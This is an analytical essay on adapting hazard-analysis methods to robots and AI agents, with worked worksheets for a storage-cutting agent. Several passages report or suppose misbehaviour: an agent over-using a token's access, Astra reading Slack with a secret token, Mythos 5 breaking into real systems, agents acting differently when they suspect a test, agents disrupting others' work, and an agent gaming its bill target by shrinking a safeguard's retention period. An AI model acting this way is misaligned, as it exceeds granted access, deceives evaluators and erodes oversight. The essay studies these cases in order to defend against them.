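*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies HAZOP to a robot that helps frail people stand up. The robot has no pipes or flow rates to examine, so the study describes what it is meant to do using UML, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers draw early in a project. One kind of diagram shows use cases, the services that a system provides. Each use case has preconditions that must be true before the robot starts, postconditions that must be true when it finishes, and invariants that must stay true throughout. For standing up, one precondition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word NO to this precondition gives a hazard in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall.

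Guiochet also applied guide words to the messages and physical contacts between person and robot, such as a push on the handles that comes too early. He reports results for a walking aid for elderly patients and two factory robots with arms. For each robot, one newly trained analyst went through the deviations, a colleague reviewed the work, and experts on the robot and its setting discussed the results. The table adds together the deviations from use cases and messages.

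| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations with a realistic meaning | Hazards listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot (PHRIENDS project) | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Walking aid (MIRAS project) | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Factory robot (SAPHARI project) | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's time. Most deviations led to the same few hazards. For example, 88 entries in the walking aid's worksheets end with the robot unbalancing the patient and the patient falling. The PHRIENDS analyst found a meaning for 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst for only 6%, yet the SAPHARI list is longer. The robots differed, but such a large gap suggests that the analysts also differed in how long they spent on unpromising combinations.

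For the walking aid, Guiochet compared the HAZOP's list of hazards with an earlier one that a safety analyst and robotics experts had produced in a workshop. The HAZOP found every hazard on the earlier list and added others, including the robot disturbing medical staff during an intervention. That can happen when the robot is working properly, so it resembles the side effects that an agent's developers would want to know about. The comparison is weak evidence, because the HAZOP used more detailed diagrams and the analyst may have known the earlier results. Guiochet also points out that the diagrams leave out the surroundings, so a scenario is drawn the same way whether it happens in bright light or in the dark.

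### Guide words for learned components

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried to account for what a robot's neural networks have learned and from what data, which diagrams of the robot's tasks don't show. They analyzed an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. A camera sends images to a network that recognizes and locates objects, and the vehicle plans its path from the network's output.

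Qi and colleagues did a HAZOP at three levels: the whole vehicle, the development of its network, and the network's internal layers. The ordinary guide words were enough for the whole vehicle. For example, NO action describes the case where the camera stops sending data and the current carries the vehicle off course. An acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. For the other two levels, they added WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED (by an attacker) and INCAPABLE (for data that nobody can label). A WRONG label on a training image lowers the network's accuracy. They call this a latent hazard because it can't damage anything until the vehicle acts on the network's output.

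The levels help engineers trace a bad output back to the person who labelled the images. But the entries become less informative closer to the network. One entry for the internal layers lists the deviation as "wrong extracting" and the cause as "wrong hyperparameter setting", meaning a bad value for one of the network's settings. This could be true of almost any network, and engineers can't learn from it which obstacle the vehicle will miss.

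A larger omission is the deep reinforcement learning that the vehicle's project used to plan motion, which Qi and colleagues left out for lack of space. It is the part most like a goal-directed agent. Their study therefore covers perception errors but not cases where the vehicle sees correctly and still chooses a harmful route.

In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues redefined the guide words relative to the user's expectations, so that MORE means the robot does more than the user expects and EARLY means it acts sooner. Five adult researchers tried the method with a humanoid robot, and 13 students aged 13 to 17 tried it with a smaller one. They considered three functions: reminding the user to take medicine, suggesting exercise, and offering a video call when the robot judges that the user is lonely.

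The workshops produced 16 entries, three of them for hazards that are not in the British standard on robot ethics. One is that a user whom the robot keeps prompting to socialize may begin to doubt their own feelings. This can happen without any malfunction, so a team that considered only the robot's specification could easily miss it. It resembles the changes in people's beliefs that impact penalties usually overlook. However, the participants had time to cover only some of the guide words and functions. Three quarters of those who answered the question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method, though this is an opinion rather than a measurement. Watson's *HCI HAZOP* also describes promising pilot workshops in which untrained participants considered harm from digital technology more generally.

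### A factory vehicle and its layers of protection

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) works through the example of a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. The vehicle uses cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and AI makes all of its steering and speed decisions. The paper's worksheets are conceptual and cover only hazards from the AI, not from the hardware. Chambers is a scientist at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which paid for the work but does not necessarily endorse it.

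| Guide word | Deviation | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| MISINTERPRETATION | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Check sensor data as it arrives |
| BIAS AMPLIFICATION | It is worse at detecting some objects, such as dark ones | Use more varied training data |
| OVERCONFIDENCE | It overestimates its clearance and tries a risky manoeuvre | Make path planning allow for uncertainty |
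| DRIFT | It moves more erratically as the factory changes | Detect the decline in real time |
| GENERALISATION FAILURE | It responds badly to an arrangement of obstacles it has not met before | Train and test in realistic simulations |

These words differ from the traditional ones, such as REVERSE, which can modify almost any intention and leaves the team to work out the result. OVERCONFIDENCE names a known fault of machine learning, so it works more like an item on a checklist. Checklists are useful, especially for engineers who haven't worked with AI, but they mostly lead people to problems that somebody has seen before. None of the five words would prompt a team to ask whether a vehicle that delivers quickly might leave its pallets in front of a fire exit, though the traditional AS WELL AS might. Chambers's fault tree includes a failure to reconcile conflicting objectives, which is closer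 to the problem of side effects, but none of the HAZOP rows he shows deals with it.

Chambers then uses layer of protection analysis to estimate how often the vehicle would hit something. This method multiplies how often a dangerous event begins by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. In his example, DRIFT causes a navigation error once every ten years, and four safeguards could prevent the collision.

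| Layer | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The vehicle detects its own abnormal behaviour and stops | 0.1 |
| An operator takes over remotely | 0.1 |
| A separate lidar system avoids the obstacle | 0.01 |
| An operator presses an emergency stop button | 0.1 |

The expected number of collisions per year is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000.

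Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, and two of these layers need an operator. Someone who has left the room can neither take over remotely nor press the button. If the two count as one layer, the result is one in 100,000 and the margin is gone. The truth may lie in between. Suppose the operator is away 5% of the time and, when present, fails to use each control in time in about 5% of emergencies. Each layer then still fails about 10% of the time, but both fail together with probability

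$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.052,$$

instead of 0.01. That gives about five collisions in a million years of operation, half of what the target allows.

Chambers notes that a tired operator could weaken the remote override. He correctly says that the emergency button does not depend on the AI software, but omits that it also depends on the operator. He warns that the vehicle's self-monitoring could share a flaw with its main AI if both learned from similar data. If the self-monitoring gave no protection, and the override and button counted as one layer, the result would be one in 10,000, ten times worse than the target. Chambers's total treats the layers as independent, even though he concludes that nobody can assume they are.

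It is also easy to mistake dependent safeguards for independent layers of protection when assessing language-model agents. Ten reviews by the same model are not independent of each other, and neither are two approvals from the same busy manager.

### OpenAI's study of Codex

In an early hazard analysis of a language model, OpenAI studied Codex, which completed programmers' code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported some of the findings, partly to encourage other developers to do similar work. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then described the method in full.

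A chemical engineer knows what a pump does before asking how it might fail, but nobody had a comparable description of Codex, so the analysts began by testing what it could do. It could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. The analysts used such results to judge how likely each hazard was, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and rated its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor).

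In one example from a hazard study of Codex, a programmer's file contains a bug and Codex continues the file with more defects, although it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. The researchers rated this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable on their scale. Security scanning, further training and better documentation would reduce the rating to 2C, at which senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk.

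Ratings like these hold only for the model assessed. Khlaaf and colleagues rated help with building weapons systems 1E because Codex could write only short, tightly specified programs, and they recommended testing its abilities continually. Another reason the analysis is now mainly of historical interest is that Codex suggested code and a person decided whether to run it, so the study covers bad suggestions rather than an agent's own actions.

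### STPA in hospitals and AI companies

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) observes that outside fields such as self-driving cars, most studies only discuss how developers might use hazard analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is an exception. It applies STPA to three systems: an alarm for blood infections in premature babies, software that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and tools that turn text into images for storyboards. Rismani did the analyses with help from people who built or used such systems, and her co-authors reviewed her work.

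The infection alarm shows why the study looked beyond the model. Even if the alarm's accuracy passed an audit, a doctor who trusted it too much could misdiagnose a baby. The study also added a cause that ordinary STPA doesn't usually consider, which is that retraining or wider use can change what a system can do faster than people update its safeguards.

The insulin software matters most here because it chooses doses to increase a reward. In STPA's terms, its reward model guides its commands, and its representation of its environment is its process model. But the unsafe action that Rismani and colleagues describe is a faulty pump releasing too little insulin. A harder case would be a working pump that delivers a high-reward dose the patient should not have. The researchers say none of their cases involves agentic AI, though they expect the method to help with it.

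Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied coding agents that an AI company uses internally. They wanted to know how the company could lose its ability to check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered HAZOP and set it aside because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, "rather than adversarial dynamics". They rejected FMEA because it concentrates on individual components. They chose STPA and two other methods instead:

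- Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing responsibilities and feedback.
- The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result.

The researchers used public documents to describe a typical company. With STECA, they found about 50 gaps, including duties, such as incident reporting, that the documents assign to nobody. The documents also name someone who can widen a model's deployment but no one who can narrow it. With STPA, they showed how a correct decision to stop an agent could come too late because the company's approval procedure was slow. With FRAM, they described how managers might relax several safeguards one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until all of them were weak.

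Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in a public document may not exist inside the company, and they did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also reported two ideas they dropped, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary quality management. Few hazard studies of AI mention their false leads, which are needed to judge how well a method separates real hazards from false ones.

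### From a hazard to a rule about tools

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turn a short hazard study into rules that a computer can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals the appointment. Listing events and sending email are both normal actions, but combining them causes the harm.

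The method adapts STPA.

1. The developers list the people whom the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, and the others at the meeting value prompt news of changes.
2. They turn each value into a loss and ask what the agent could do to cause it.
3. They write requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must tell everyone attending about a change.
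4. They rewrite the requirements as rules about tools. Information that is private from a recipient must not reach the email tool, and one email to each person must directly follow every change.

A program outside the agent would check each tool call. It could allow the call, block it, require another call, or ask the user. The checks depend on which information is private, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring tools to label their data.

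The rules were tested in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for a violation. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The agent could still move a meeting and notify people while following the rules. The checking program for a real agent had not yet been built.

The guarantee covers the rules but not the list of hazards behind them. If a calendar labels a private appointment as public, the rule lets it through. The shortened method also omits STPA's control diagram and its four forms of unsafe command. These might have exposed a problem with the second rule, which requires an agent that tries five new times for a meeting to send everyone five emails. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that could do anything.

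### What the researchers checked

| Study | System | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Guiochet | Three robots | Expert review; an earlier hazard list for the walking aid |
| Qi and colleagues | Underwater vehicle | Worked example only |
| Menon and colleagues | Two social robots | A standard's list of ethical hazards |
| Chambers | Factory vehicle | Worked example only |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | Codex | Tests of the model's abilities before the analysis |
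| Rismani and colleagues | Alarm, insulin software, image tools | Published research and experts |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agents in a typical AI company | Public documents |
| Doshi and colleagues | Calendar agent | A formal model of the rules |

Agreement with experts or with another list of hazards is weaker evidence than a comparison with accidents. In Suokas's work on industrial plants, HAZOP scored lower against accident reports than against the combined hazards found by several methods. The studies of AI systems probably look better than they should for the same reason. An expert review won't reveal hazards that the experts and the analysts both miss.

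### Worksheets for the storage agent

The following worksheets are illustrative and do not come from a real study. They apply both methods to the agent that has to cut a company's storage bill by 30%. The company's one-sentence instruction is not detailed enough to serve as a design intent, so the example uses Guiochet's three kinds of condition.

- **Precondition:** the agent knows which records the company must keep.
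- **Postcondition:** the monthly bill is at least 30% lower.
- **Invariant:** people and programs can still open the files they need, when they need them.

The company wrote only the postcondition. Most of the possible harm comes from breaking the invariant, which someone on the study team would have to write.

The HAZOP rows combine likely steps in the agent's plan with traditional guide words and some of Chambers's.

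| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files nobody needs | MISINTERPRETATION | The agent includes contract records because nobody has opened them for a year | The company loses evidence it must keep | Permission: the agent cannot change folders that the legal department has marked |
| Move files to cheaper storage | LATE | A price list takes five hours to open | The nightly billing program uses old prices | Test: let the agent finish in a copy of the system, then run a month of scheduled programs |
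| Compress logs | OVERCONFIDENCE | The agent removes the originals without opening the compressed copies | Engineers cannot investigate a fault | Constraint: another program must restore each copy and match it to the original first |
| Change the storage plan | PART OF | The agent compares prices but not other terms, and the new plan keeps no old versions | The next mistaken edit is permanent | Permission: only a manager can confirm a new plan |
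| Ask staff to clear their folders | MORE | The agent sends a reminder every day | People delete useful files to stop the messages | Constraint: one message per person each month, in wording a manager has approved |
| Repeat the job every month | DRIFT | The agent still uses January's idea of an idle file when an audit begins in March | Auditors wait days for documents | Test: replay a year of file use and count the files people needed after the agent would have moved them |

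For the STPA rows, the hazard is that someone cannot get a file they need. The agent has nine tools, counting reading invoices and reading replies separately, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 36 combinations before the team considers context. Here is one example of each way.

| Form | Unsafe control action | Why it might happen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not restore a file that an employee reports missing | The message arrives after the agent has finished | Constraint: a named employee also receives every reply and can restore files |
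| Given | The agent deletes a backup when the original is damaged | It checked that the original exists, not that it opens | Permission: the agent can only send files to a holding area, which an administrator empties after 90 days |
| Wrong time or order | The agent moves a file while another program is writing to it | Its tools show a file's size and date, but not whether it is in use | Constraint: the storage system refuses to move open files |
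| Wrong duration | The agent stops halfway through moving a set of linked files | It has reached the 30% target | Test: stop the agent at random points and check that other programs still work |

Every tool in these ten rows can work as its makers intended. The rows also cover several pathways seen in real incidents, including wrong beliefs, effects through other people and delayed effects. But such rows are easy to write after reading about those incidents, so the worksheets don't show that a team would have thought of them before the incidents happened.

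Guide words applied to the steps of a plan also miss the pathway by which PocketOS lost its database, a token that allowed more than its purpose required, because the token isn't in the plan. To find it, the team would have to treat each login and token within the agent's reach as a separate node. The guide word AS WELL AS would then prompt the team to ask what else the token allows.

### Choosing a permission, a constraint or a test

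When a task never requires an action, the simplest response is to withhold permission for it. The storage agent does not need access to legal records, so the company can block access without predicting why the agent might try to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this principle of least privilege for agents that gain abilities beyond what their task requires. Its examples include permissions limited to a single task and fresh authorization for each action.

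A constraint suits an action that the agent sometimes needs to take, if a program can check when the action is safe. For example, the agent has to move files to do its job, and the storage system can check whether a file is open. If nobody can specify the condition, such as how soon a file might be needed again, developers can at least run a test and consider the resulting number before deployment.

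Someone should also test the agent's permissions by trying the forbidden action with the agent's own login, in a copy of the system, and confirming that the action fails. Without such a test, a hazard team at PocketOS might well have recorded the token's narrow purpose as a safeguard without checking what else the token allowed.

These responses also make the agent less useful. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agents, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy, tool use and open-ended pursuit of goals that made the systems agents. Immature methods for assessing risk also held the developers back. A hazard study could help them limit only what they need to. For example, a company that knows why deleting backups is dangerous can let the agent compress logs without asking for approval.

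The team then has to study its own solutions, as Taylor and colleagues learned at the Danish distillation unit. Suppose the storage bill is $10,000 a month and the agent has to cut it by $3,000. It finds $1,000 in savings by compressing logs and $2,000 by deleting duplicates, but the company still pays to store the duplicates for the 90 days they stay in the holding area. The next bill is therefore $9,000, and an agent that judges its success by the bill has a reason to remove another $2,000 of files, or to shorten the 90 days if its billing tools allow that. The company should count the cost of storing files in the holding area as already saved, and prevent the agent from changing the 90-day setting.

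## Hazard studies run by software and language models

The two worksheets for the storage agent have ten rows in total. The agent has nine tools, so even a job of five tool calls has $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible sequences. A team that spent one minute on each sequence would need about 123 eight-hour days, without considering which files the calls affect. Most of these sequences are pointless or harmless, but somebody has to find the few harmful ones. Chemical engineers have been trying to automate this kind of search since the 1970s.

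### Passing deviations from unit to unit

Hazid, a program developed at Loughborough University in England, does a HAZOP from a plant's drawing. *An Expert User's Trial of the Hazid System for Computer-Aided Hazop Emulation* (McCoy, Crawley and Chung, 2004) describes how it works.

1. A library holds a model of each type of equipment. The model consists of links between variables such as flow and pressure. A link is direct if both variables move the same way, and reverse if they move in opposite ways.
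2. Other links run from faults to deviations and from deviations to consequences.
3. The program reads the drawing and joins the models wherever a pipe joins the equipment, which gives one network for the whole plant.
4. It then searches the network for paths that lead from a fault to a consequence.
5. A second library describes the fluids, so the program can drop a fire from the list if the leaking liquid doesn't burn.

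The reactor and the distillation column that share a water main show what this can do. Suppose the valve on the reactor's line sticks open. More water to the reactor means less pressure in the main (a reverse link), less pressure in the main means less water to the column (direct), and less water to the column means higher pressure inside it (reverse). Multiplying the signs gives

$$(-)\times(+)\times(-) = +,$$

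so more flow to the reactor raises the pressure in the column. A team that was concentrating on the reactor's pipe might not have looked that far. The program always does, provided that the main is on the drawing. But the links carry directions and no amounts, so it reports the same chain whether the main could supply ten columns or barely one.

Crawley, an experienced safety engineer, tried Hazid on a drawing used for teaching HAZOP, which showed a small gas plant with deliberate mistakes. Preparing the drawing took about three hours and the analysis took less than 35 seconds. By the usual rule of thumb, a team of six would have spent 27 hours in meetings on the plant's nine major items. Hazid listed about 150 combinations of faults and consequences. It handled flow, level and temperature well but often predicted excess pressure that could not occur. It also missed leaks inside heat exchangers,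 because the rule for them wasn't working. Crawley found that working alone to separate the real issues from the trivial ones was harder than sitting through a team's meetings.

An earlier HAZOP of part of the same plant had found at least 35 errors. McCoy and colleagues do not report how many of these Hazid also found, which would have been the most useful number. McCoy worked for the company that was bringing Hazid to market.

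### Why the programs did not replace teams

Older trials of Hazid measured discrimination, the share of listed entries that are real. Pasman and Rogers report that reviewers judged roughly 10–30% of Hazid's scenarios correct and useful, though they add that others claim much better results for their own programs. At 20%, a team would have to read about five entries to find one worth discussing.

Heino (1999), in *Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification*, blames industry's lack of interest in hazard identification programs mainly on incorrect and incomplete results, and partly on the work of entering the data. The programs relied on general rules about how equipment behaves and contained little information about the particular chemicals. Heino added rules about chemicals and their reactions, which helped. Such rules cover only what chemists know, so a program using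 them could not have predicted the unknown reaction at T2 Laboratories. Wakeman, Chung and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, compared reports from Hazid's analysis program with ordinary HAZOP reports and identified four rules of thumb that human teams use and the program lacked.

J. R. Taylor, first author on the Danish distillation unit study, later used automated HAZOP for more than 30 years. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) draws on several full-scale validation studies and many industrial projects. It reports that the programs had still not displaced the expensive manual method, but that combining them with manual work significantly improved the quality of studies and saved a limited but worthwhile amount of effort. This is one engineer's account of a long career with the technique, but the result makes sense, because a program checks every pipe with the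 same care and people know things that no drawing shows. Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present when HAZOP began, warned that automation would lose that knowledge.

Newer programs have done little to change this. One for pharmaceutical batch plants cut study time by about half, according to Pasman and Rogers, and a Chinese one reuses more than 900 past cases from petrochemical plants. *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) reviewed 75 papers published between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the tools were still not fully automated and lacked a comprehensive knowledge base.

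An agent would be harder to model than a plant. Nobody has a library that links "delete file" to the billing program that needs the file, or to the contract that requires the company to keep it. Links between variables also suit a plant in steady operation better than one that moves through stages, where the danger of an action depends on what has already happened. For example, deleting the originals is safe only after the agent has checked the copies. Palmer and Chung, in *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies*, handled this by having their program track the plant's state as it works through the operating instructions. However, the program needs those instructions in advance, and the storage agent writes its own as it goes.

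### Language models as analysts

A language model needs no hand-built library because its training data already includes a great deal about pumps, contracts and backups. It is less clear whether the model can use that knowledge to find hazards.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about unsafe commands in three versions of a simple water heater. They marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or wrong. They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something wrong in 59%. Wrong words rose from 11% of the text for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex. One error was the claim that the valve letting water into the tank had no effect on the temperature of the water coming out.

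Diemert and Weber also told ChatGPT that there were no dangers beyond the ones they listed. In preliminary experiments without that statement, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing. A team would want such suggestions, but the main experiment excluded them.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone, but thought that with careful design it might do better than human experts. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked it to analyse a satellite. Thomas asks whether the person correcting ChatGPT must already be able to identify the right hazards. If so, using ChatGPT reduces the typing involved but not the thinking.

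Those models are now old, and later studies use better ones, though some of these were out of date by publication. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o and three other models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity is a poor measure of validity because "the valve fails open and pressure rises" and "the valve fails shut and pressure rises" share nearly all their words, though at most one may be true of a given plant. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which fewer than 13 would be valid even at the highest rate. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models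 powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses in ChatGPT and Gemini when they did STPA and FRAM on their own.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. In every case, the malfunction was that the car produced drive force nobody had asked for. Each model received the speed, road, weather and other details, and had to describe what would happen, who was at risk and how serious the risk was. Another language model compared the answers with those of certified engineers.

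On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored close to 1 for listing who was at risk. The best score for getting the chain of events right was 0.200, equivalent to about 1.8 on the judge's five-point scale, and the best score for assigning the risk class was 0.261. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of hazardous cases they wrongly put in the class with no special safety requirements from 14.9% to 41.0%.

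Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing risk on their own. That conclusion seems generous, given the 0.200 result. Their test also tells the model what the malfunction is, so it measures how well the model traces the consequences of a known fault, not whether the model would have identified the fault itself.

Software can stop a language model from skipping parts of a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that does this. For each command, the tool creates a blank entry for each of the four ways it could be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This covers every command in the control structure, but the model draws that structure itself, and any command it leaves out gets no entries.

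They also had the tool analyse itself. An earlier STPA of such tools had led to 29 principles, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. The tool produced 26 of them when it ran on a stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15 when it ran on a weaker pair.

| Analyst and system | Share of known items found | Share of output judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Danish team, distillation unit | About 90% | About 90% |
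| Hazid, process plants | – | 10–30% |
| ChatGPT in 2023, water heater | – | 35% of words useful |
| Four models, plant diagram | – | 19–37% |
| Two Claude models, their own STPA tool | 26 of 29 principles | – |

The second column comes closest to measuring completeness, and most of it is blank. The last row isn't comparable with the first, because the Danish team could check its list against a plant that had started up, whereas the principles came from an earlier use of the same method. On discrimination, the four models did about as well as Hazid had a quarter of a century earlier. Newer models would probably do better, but the studies don't show by how much.

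Agents have begun to produce whole studies. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) includes an agent's HAZOP of an ammonia plant, with 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. That is about four deviations per node, whereas combining five parameters with seven guide words would give 35, though a human team would also skip many of those combinations. The project marks every entry as a proposal, and no HAZOP team has reviewed them.

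### Who should look first

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that the worst order is to have a model write the study first and engineers correct it afterward. The model's list shapes what the engineers consider a hazard. They spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for others, and they doubt any hazard the model left out. Managers who have watched a model finish in minutes then allow less time for the study. Siddique treats these four effects as multiplying one another.

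Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 55% of the hazards and a model 50%. If they work separately, and their omissions are unrelated, together they find

$$1 - 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.775.$$

Suppose the engineer reads the model's list first, and each of the four effects reduces the engineer's remaining ability by 20%. The engineer's share falls to $0.55 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.23$, and the total falls to about 61%. If each effect halved that ability instead, the total would be about 52%, which is worse than the engineer alone.

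Nobody has measured these effects in hazard studies. Siddique estimates that engineers would spend 60–70% of their effort on checking, and supports the general argument with research on automation from other fields. In one experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The remedy takes little effort in any case. The team can make its own list first and then ask the model to find gaps, or the team and the model can work separately before a lead analyst merges the results.

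### Letting the agent act

In a simulated trial, one model invents a situation, the agent works in it with simulated tools, and a judge, usually another model, checks the log for harm. For the storage agent, the first model might invent a company with 4,000 files, a billing program that runs every night and a contract that requires the company to keep certain records. The agent then carries out its one-sentence instruction. Developers can repeat this thousands of times with different companies.

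A trial can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to list, and recognizing harm in a record is easier than foreseeing it. OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra was a similar exercise, except that the situations came from real conversations. A hazard team might have written "uses the wrong login" on a worksheet, but would probably not have foreseen that Astra would use a service's secret token to read Slack messages when asked about duplicate notifications.

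A judge can still raise false alarms when it only has to recognize harm. Suppose one run in 1,000 does harm, and the judge flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 9 of the 10 harmful runs and about 100 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. That is a smaller share than Hazid's, although a person could read the 109 flagged records in a few days. Wu and colleagues found that their judge's scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on 180 sampled answers. But their judge could compare each answer with an expert's, which a judge in a simulated trial usually can't do.

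The trials can't show a harm that depends on a situation the model never generates, and they can easily miss one that depends on a rare situation. Suppose the invented company has a record-keeping contract in one trial out of 500, and the agent deletes the records in a fifth of those. Harm then occurs in one trial out of 2,500 on average, so 1,000 trials have only a 33% chance of showing it. Combining the simulation with a study by people does more than either would alone. Once a team has written "contract records" in a worksheet row, developers can put a contract in every trial, and ten trials then have an 89% chance of showing the deletion.

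Agents may also act differently when they recognize a test. In some of OpenAI's replays, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it could have suspected this in others without writing it down. This can bias the results either way, because an agent may be more careful if it expects someone to be watching, or less careful if it believes nothing is real. Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly believed nothing was real when it broke into real systems.

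### When the analyst resembles the agent

Suppose the same model generates the situations, acts as the agent and judges the results. If it has no information about companies' duty to keep some records, it won't generate a situation in which a contract requires keeping files, won't spare those files as the agent and won't flag their deletion as the judge. More runs won't fix this, and could make the results seem more reliable than they are.

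Imagine 100 real hazards, of which the model can never recognize 20 and finds each of the other 80 in 70% of its runs. One run finds about 56, and two runs have about 39 in common. The fish-counting formula then gives

$$N = \frac{56 \times 56}{39.2} = 80,$$

which leaves out exactly the hazards that the model can't see. After ten runs, the list would stop growing at 80 and look complete.

Using two different models should help if they miss different hazards, but their lists need to be compared carefully. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported total disagreement whenever the models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared words, but its match rate was still 43–61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. Finding too few matches would make the total estimated by the formula above too high.

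The tool's analysis of itself offers indirect evidence of how serious the problem is in practice. The weaker pair of models missed far more of the principles than the stronger pair, so ability matters as well as resemblance. But a hazard that all such models overlook might never have become a principle. Wu and colleagues checked whether their judge, a Qwen model, favoured answers from other Qwen models by having GPT-5.5 judge the same answers. The two judges agreed with human experts almost equally well. This is reassuring about favouritism in marking, but it is little evidence about hazards that neither model would think of.

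Some of the evidence from real agents is more encouraging. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the results of its break-ins one at a time mostly recognized that the systems were real, so the model had the knowledge but didn't use it during the task. The agents in ClashBench often recognized that they were about to disrupt someone else's work and went ahead anyway. A copy of the same model, asked only to look for hazards, could probably list such hazards. The objection is strongest for facts that no copy knows, such as a contract that nobody mentioned to it. For those, an employee of the company would be a better addition to the team than a second model.

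A direct test would use incidents that agents have already caused. Researchers could give the design documents from before each incident to the model behind the agent, a model from another developer and a human team, then count how often each listed the pathway that led to the loss. The incidents would have to be unpublished, because a model exposed to reports about the PocketOS token, for example, could repeat the reported pathway instead of deriving it from the design documents.

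## Whether the methods carry over to an agent that optimizes

A hazard identification method has to suit the system being studied, however fast the analyst is. The case for using hazard studies on agents has four premises: the studies find unexpected interactions in process plants; the conditions that let them do so also hold for goal-directed agents; the studies can find the side effects that matter; and developers can turn the findings into constraints or tests. The third premise is the most doubtful, because an agent that can't take one harmful route to its goal may take another.

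### Interactions in plants

Industry's record supports the premise about plants only loosely. Suokas and Pyy judged that the older methods would identify 55% of accident causes, but they did not count interactions separately. Suppose a fifth of the causes were interactions. A method that found 65% of the other causes and only 15% of the interactions would score

$$0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.55.$$

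The published figure is therefore compatible with a method that is poor at the one thing the argument needs.

A defender of the methods can reply that teams did find some interactions. The Danish analysts, for example, traced an operator's error to a storage tank outside their unit. Some successes of this kind are enough to show that hazard studies *can* identify interactions, which makes the methods worth trying on agents, but they don't justify treating a finished study as evidence that an agent is safe.

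### Design intent without a design

HAZOP needs a clear design intent, which is partly why Carlucci and colleagues set it aside for coding agents. A chemical engineer can say what a pipe is for, but nobody can say what a group of weights in a neural network is for, because the agent's behavior came from training and no designer wrote it down.

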